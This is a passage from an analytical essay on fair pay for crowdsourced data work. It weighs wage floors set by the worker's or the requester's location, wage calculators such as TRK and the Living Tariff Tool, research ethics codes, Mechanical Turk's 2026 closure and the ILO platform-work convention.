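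Amazon had the final say over workers' income from Mechanical Turk because it could close the platform. When it did, even a worker whose requesters all paid $20 an hour would have lost that income. *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported the decision on August 28, about a month before the closing date. Kauffman saw it as a company walking away from workers once its business model no longer suited it.

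Sinders accepts much of this objection. She compared TRK to a band aid and wrote that it wasn't a major solution even for Mechanical Turk, let alone for machine learning as a whole. She blamed low prices on platform incentives and the invisibility of gig work as well as on requesters' misunderstandings. Diehm and Sinders likewise wrote that "building new tools is not enough" to protect workers.

This is a good defense against the charge that TRK treats exploitation as a design problem, but anyone who makes it can no longer claim that the calculator could have raised wages much across Mechanical Turk. They can still claim that some requesters would pay more if they knew the hourly wage they were paying, and the 11 interviewees who had picked a price more or less at random make that plausible. The requester with 405,709 tasks is an argument for the legislation that Sinders thought the deeper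 problems needed.

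## Whose living wage should set the price, and who should guarantee it?

A law on pay for data work would have to set a wage, and so would any requester who wanted to pay fairly without waiting for a law. The choice is difficult when the requester is in Boston and the worker is in Cairo. The price could be based on the living wage in the worker's city, the living wage in the requester's city, or a single rate for everyone, such as TRK's $11 an hour.

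### One task, two countries

Suppose a task takes two minutes, so a worker completes 30 an hour. Legal minimum wages are easier to look up than living wages, and they show the size of the gap between countries. The US federal minimum is $7.25 an hour. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026), a survey of people who do data work there through online platforms, gives Egypt's minimum as 7,000 pounds a month, or about $147. That is about 85 cents an hour for a 40-hour week. The table gives the break-even price of the task.

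| Wage floor | American requester, Egyptian worker | Egyptian requester, American worker |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum where the worker lives | $0.03 | $0.24 |
| Minimum where the requester is | $0.24 | $0.03 |
| TRK's fixed $11 | $0.37 | $0.37 |

For 1,000 tasks, the American requester would owe Egyptian workers about $28 at Egypt's minimum wage, $242 at the American minimum wage and $367 at TRK's rate.

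The case for using the worker's location is that a living wage should cover a decent life where the worker lives, and rent and food cost different amounts in Cairo and Seattle. But this rule gives requesters a reason to hire wherever people are poorest, and workers in different places can earn different amounts for identical labels. Requesters would also need to know where the worker lives, and many on Mechanical Turk did not.

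Requesters always know their own location, so they can pay by its minimum wage. Doing so removes the saving from hiring abroad, since a university would pay a worker in Egypt at least what it must pay an employee on campus. The rule works badly in the other direction because an Egyptian laboratory could offer an American 3 cents. It also protects workers only as much as the requester's local minimum does. Academe Blog's *Academia and the Ethics of Crowdsourced Research* (2021) notes that many researchers at American universities paid crowdworkers less than even $7.25.

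A fixed rate is the simplest to apply and check because it doesn't require knowing anyone's location. But someone has to choose the rate and keep it up to date. TRK's $11 is about 13 times Egypt's minimum wage and a little over half of Seattle's.

### Would a high floor cost workers their jobs?

A requester with $242 to spend can buy 1,000 labels at the American minimum or about 8,500 at the Egyptian one. If requesters had to pay Egyptian workers the American minimum, some would buy fewer labels, and others would hire in their own country, where language and payment are simpler. Egyptian workers could then lose work because of a rule meant to raise their pay.

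At $7.25 an hour, a worker earns Egypt's monthly minimum wage in about 20 hours instead of 173, so the work available could shrink a great deal before total earnings fell. But the remaining work might go to a few people, leaving the rest with nothing. Some work is also hard to move elsewhere because it depends on knowing a place or a language. Yang and colleagues, whose 2025 paper Sinders co-wrote, reject the idea that low-paid data work is a favor to poor communities. They write that requesting it "is not charity", since the AI industry needs the workers as much as the workers need jobs. That answers the moral claim, but they don't estimate how many jobs a higher wage floor would eliminate. The risk of job losses is greatest with a uniform rate far above local wages.

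Many workers take these jobs because they need the money, which weakens another objection, that the pay must be acceptable to them because they chose the work. In the Egyptian survey, 83 percent gave financial necessity as their main reason for working on platforms, and three in four depended on platforms to earn enough to pay their bills. They averaged only 12.3 hours a week on the platforms, so for many the income was a supplement they couldn't do without. Kauffman writes that companies marketed such work to single parents, caregivers and people with disabilities, who faced barriers to ordinary employment. People in that position may well be better off with a badly paid task than with none, which is a good reason not to abolish the work but doesn't show that 3 cents is a fair price for it.

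### The 2025 principles

*Ethics of Data Work*, by Yang and colleagues, sets out principles for what academic requesters owe the people they hire. The nine co-authors include researchers, designers and data workers. They developed the principles from two focus groups, with data workers and requesters, and two expert workshops at the Weizenbaum Institute in September and November 2024. They also reviewed the ethics codes of scientific associations, which rarely mention data workers. The Association of Internet Researchers, for example, acknowledges in its guidelines that pay per task is often poor but gives no concrete advice about it.

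Under the principles, requesters should respect living wages and collective agreements. Where living wages "are not in place", they should follow the standards of their own institution's country. The quoted phrase is ambiguous, but it probably refers to places without an established living-wage figure, since few governments enforce a living wage. The fallback will usually raise the price when a German or American university hires in a poorer country, but it could lower the price when an Egyptian university hires an American, and the paper has no rule for that case.

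The other payment rules cover much that TRK's sliders leave out. A time estimate should allow for reading the description, a poor internet connection and mistakes in the task. Requesters should pay extra when workers find errors or improve the task, and should count platform fees and currency exchange when they set the price. A worker who completes 90 or 95 percent of a task successfully should still get part of the payment.

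Yang and colleagues list unpaid waiting among the problems workers face, but their payment rules don't include an amount for requesters to add for it. They also give no formula for turning the rules into a price. As of June 2026, their project page still listed only the paper as a publication and did not mention their planned tool for writing task instructions.

### A calculator that starts from the worker's costs

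The Living Tariff Tool does supply a formula. WageIndicator built it with GIZ, the German development agency. Its calculation, as WageIndicator's *FAQ* (2026) sets it out, adds four amounts:

living tariff = local living wage + equipment + overhead + taxes and social security

The living wage covers food, housing, transport, clothing, health, education and a 5 percent allowance for unexpected events. Equipment for an online worker would include a laptop and an internet connection. Overhead is time that no client pays for, such as administration, training, looking for jobs and waiting between them. The tool subtracts this time from the working month and divides the money needed by the remaining hours.

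Suppose a worker needs $800 a month and works 160 hours, so they must earn $5 an hour. In WageIndicator's *Towards a Living Tariff*, the foundation's data director, Daniela Ceccon, gives the example of ten unpaid minutes of waiting per hour. That leaves about 133 paid hours, which raises the required rate to $6 an hour and the price of a two-minute task from 17 cents to 20. Workers can adjust the waiting time and other assumptions to their own circumstances.

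The table sets the two approaches beside TRK's omissions.

| Missing from TRK's sliders | Yang and colleagues' principles | Living Tariff Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's location | Living wage, with the requester's country as fallback | Local living wage |
| Reliable task times | Allow for reading, slow internet and errors | None, since it calculates a rate and not a task price |
| Time spent finding work | Named as a problem, but without a payment rule | Included and adjustable |
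| Rejected or faulty tasks | Avoid unpaid work and offer partial pay | No separate allowance |
| Equipment and internet | Payment should cover them | Included |
| Taxes and social security | No specific rule | Included |

The tool assumes a household of two adults with the country's average number of children, and does not adjust for a sole earner. WageIndicator updates living costs every quarter, but the tool covered only six countries in May 2026, according to WageIndicator's *How Journalists And Researchers Can Use The Living Tariff Tool* (2026). BMZ Digital.Global's *Paying extra for the gig* reports that the pilots were in Kenya, Pakistan, Indonesia and India. A requester hiring in one of those countries could replace the $11 in TRK's break-even formula with the tool's hourly rate, but a requester hiring worldwide could not.

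### Rules for researchers

The code of ethics of NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, already requires anyone using crowdsourcing or contract work to respect the minimum hourly rate "in the region where the work is carried out". This rate is a legal minimum rather than a living wage, so 3 cents for the two-minute task would satisfy the rule in Egypt, while 71 cents would be required in Seattle in 2026.

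Fairwork, an Oxford Internet Institute project that assesses companies, is separate from Whiting and colleagues' Fair Work script. Under its AI principles, companies earn one point for paying the local minimum wage and another for paying the local living wage, both after workers' own expenses. The task price must at least equal the local hourly wage multiplied by the estimated time, and workers must see that estimate before they accept. This is the same calculation TRK uses, but with a local wage. For the living-wage point, Fairwork also checks that pay doesn't consistently fall below that wage when time spent searching and waiting counts as work.

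Researchers who follow such rules still depend on their time estimates. *Beyond Fact Retrieval* (2025), a study of memory in language models, paid Upwork freelancers $5 for 40 samples. The researchers expected this to take 30 minutes at most, which gives $10 an hour, and confirmed that this rate exceeded the federal minimum where the annotators lived. But anyone who needed more than about 41 minutes earned less than the U.S. federal minimum of $7.25 an hour, and in Washington State, paying an employee $10 an hour would have been illegal.

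A more generous project, *From Variance to Invariance* (2026), paid four students €912.60 each to annotate documents. The researchers allowed four minutes for each of 488 documents and ten for each of 104 others, about 50 hours in total, or €18.30 an hour. If the work had taken 50% longer, the students would have earned €12.20 an hour, less than the university's lowest rate for student assistants, €13.52. Paying for recorded hours would have moved the risk of underestimating the time from the students to the researchers.

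### Who should own the platform?

All these standards rely on requesters or companies adopting them. In 2019, Sinders ran workshops for Feminist Data Set in which people from more than ten countries, including India, Turkey, Brazil and South Korea, considered what a fairer Mechanical Turk would look like. Diehm and Sinders report in their New Design Congress essay that participants struggled to find ways to improve it while it remained a for-profit company. The participants suggested making such a platform part of local government or a public library, or setting it up as a large nonprofit. Diehm and Sinders added member-governed platform cooperatives as an option and proposed combining simple open-source software with worker-run tools like Turkopticon.

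Amazon's sales pitch gives some support to the participants' doubts. On the Mechanical Turk home page, Amazon told requesters that its "pay-per-task model" could significantly lower their costs. A platform that attracts customers with lower costs has a reason to resist a wage floor. But Diehm and Sinders go further, concluding that for-profit businesses amplify the imbalances workers suffer and so can't be intersectionally feminist. Although a speculative workshop can produce good ideas about ownership, it can't show that every company would fail or that a library would succeed.

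A cooperative would still need requesters willing to pay its prices, and a library would need a budget. Neither proposal included cost estimates or a plan for competing with cheaper services. A different owner could change who makes the decisions. Workers who governed a platform could set a minimum task price, decide when a requester may reject work, and vote on whether to close the platform.

### An annotation project with workshops

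In *Reimagining Data Work*, Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026) describe a smaller experiment in sharing control over data labeling. Between December 2024 and October 2025, 79 people from 35 countries labeled news articles about feminicide, the killing of women because of their gender. Most were activists, journalists or researchers who knew the subject. They marked harmful practices, such as blaming the victim, and good ones, such as explaining the wider problem.

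Participants could change the categories as well as apply them. Spanish speakers pointed out that the passive voice often excuses the killer, and the researchers added it to the list. An English example of sensational language, "passionate outburst", had been translated as *crimen pasional*, a phrase long used to excuse such murders. After that, the team held separate workshops in Spanish and English. A requester who bought the same labels one at a time from strangers would probably have missed these problems.

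The payments were as follows:

- The introductory workshop was unpaid. The team said it was a first meeting with possible collaborators, and that paying everyone would have been difficult with 113 people registered.
- Participants in the later workshops received $60 for a preparatory session and a two-hour workshop, and those who led small groups received $100.
- The 28 people who went on to label articles on their own received $40 each, plus $50 to $150 for those who labeled more.

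These rates did not vary by country. The researchers recognized that the same sum is worth much more in some places than in others, and were still considering how far pay should reflect this.

The payment for labeling shows why task times matter even in a project this careful. Someone who labeled one article got $40. The most anyone labeled was 60, for at most $190, or about $3.17 an article. At that rate, the work would pay $19 an hour if each article took ten minutes, and $6.33 if each took half an hour. Gao and colleagues don't report the times, so the hourly wage is unknown. They chose not to pay strictly by output because they didn't want to reward only speed and volume.

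The researchers also set the pay themselves. They considered asking participants, but thought this would burden people with a decision they had little power to influence, given the budget and the rules on international payments. Participants had a real say over the categories but almost none over the wage. Feedback on pay was mostly positive, though the researchers acknowledge that complaints may have gone unspoken. Some payments came late, and researchers had to advance money themselves.

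This was a short project for people who cared about its subject, and probably few of them expected to live on the income. It is good evidence that collaboration can improve labels, but it doesn't show how to provide steady work for people who label data for a living.

### The closure of Mechanical Turk

News of the closure broke on August 25, 2026. In the notice on its home page, Amazon said it regularly evaluates its services and had decided to close this one "following an assessment". It gave no more specific reason. TechSpot reported that the platform had been losing ground to newer competitors and AI-based services, which is a plausible explanation.

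Kauffman writes that only a fraction of workers and requesters saw the notice at first, and most of the workers she encountered heard about it from one another. Amazon then emailed everyone on August 27, thanking workers and asking them to update their payment details. That gave people in more than 200 countries about a month to replace the income. In response, Kauffman asks who is responsible for the people whose labor makes technological progress possible. She wants Congress to protect data workers specifically, since it tends to focus on AI's effects on traditional workplaces.

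Longer notice, severance pay or some say in the decision would have cushioned the loss, but as independent contractors the workers had no general right to any of these.

### What data workers earn now

Much of the work now advertised has an hourly rate. On December 5, 2026, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* listed 4,968 open roles, with a median advertised rate of $50 an hour. The day before, *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the same site, counted 3,988 roles that stated an hourly rate, or about four in five. Many of these jobs call for specialists, and only 18 percent were open to people worldwide. Rates vary widely. In law, medicine and finance, Surge AI advertised $300 an hour for roles open to US residents, while Volga Partners advertised $24.

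Data workers can earn less per hour than their advertised rate because some of their waiting time is unpaid. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report by the Communications Workers of America with the nonprofit TechEquity, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States, many of them working for contractors to large technology companies. Their median wage was $15 an hour, and their median week had 29 paid hours, which comes to $22,620 a year. About a quarter spent more than eight hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30 percent said they were paid when no tasks were available. Someone paid $15 an hour for 29 hours who also waited eight hours without pay would effectively earn $11.76 an hour. The sample is small, and a union has an interest in publicizing low pay, but workers are the best source on unpaid waiting.

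Pay at the bottom is far lower. In a survey for *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026), 27 data workers, around a fifth of those who took part, reported earning less than $100 a month before tax. Some may have worked only a few hours a week, so the figure can't be converted into an hourly wage.

Hourly pay seems to be the most common arrangement in advertised AI-training jobs, though no count covers the whole industry. Some work is still priced by the task. *Data Work in Egypt* describes platform work as paid by the piece, the hour or the project. When the rate is hourly, requesters no longer need TRK to convert a task price, but workers still need to know how many hours they'll get. Companies' promises about pay tend to be cautious. In its *Crowd Code of Ethics*, Appen, which bought CrowdFlower, says it will "strive to" pay above the minimum wage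 in its markets.

### What governments have agreed to

Governments can require what a code of ethics only recommends. On June 12, 2026, the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for labor standards, adopted Convention 193 on platform work. Human Rights Watch's *ILO adopts landmark treaty on gig work* (2026) calls it the first global treaty to set binding standards for gig work. The convention binds only countries that ratify it and takes effect a year after the second ratification, so it cannot take effect before June 2027.

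The International Labour Organization's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) covers online work as well as driving and delivery. By default, it applies the law of the country where the work takes place, though national laws and other agreements can set a different rule. In the two-minute task example, an Egyptian worker would normally get the Egyptian minimum, whoever the requester was.

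Even that minimum is guaranteed only to employees. For everyone else, governments must "give consideration" to whether the same protection should apply. They must also make sure companies classify workers correctly, which could turn some contractors into employees. A worker on a platform like Mechanical Turk who remained a contractor would have a right to receive the agreed payment on time and in full, even if it was 3 cents.
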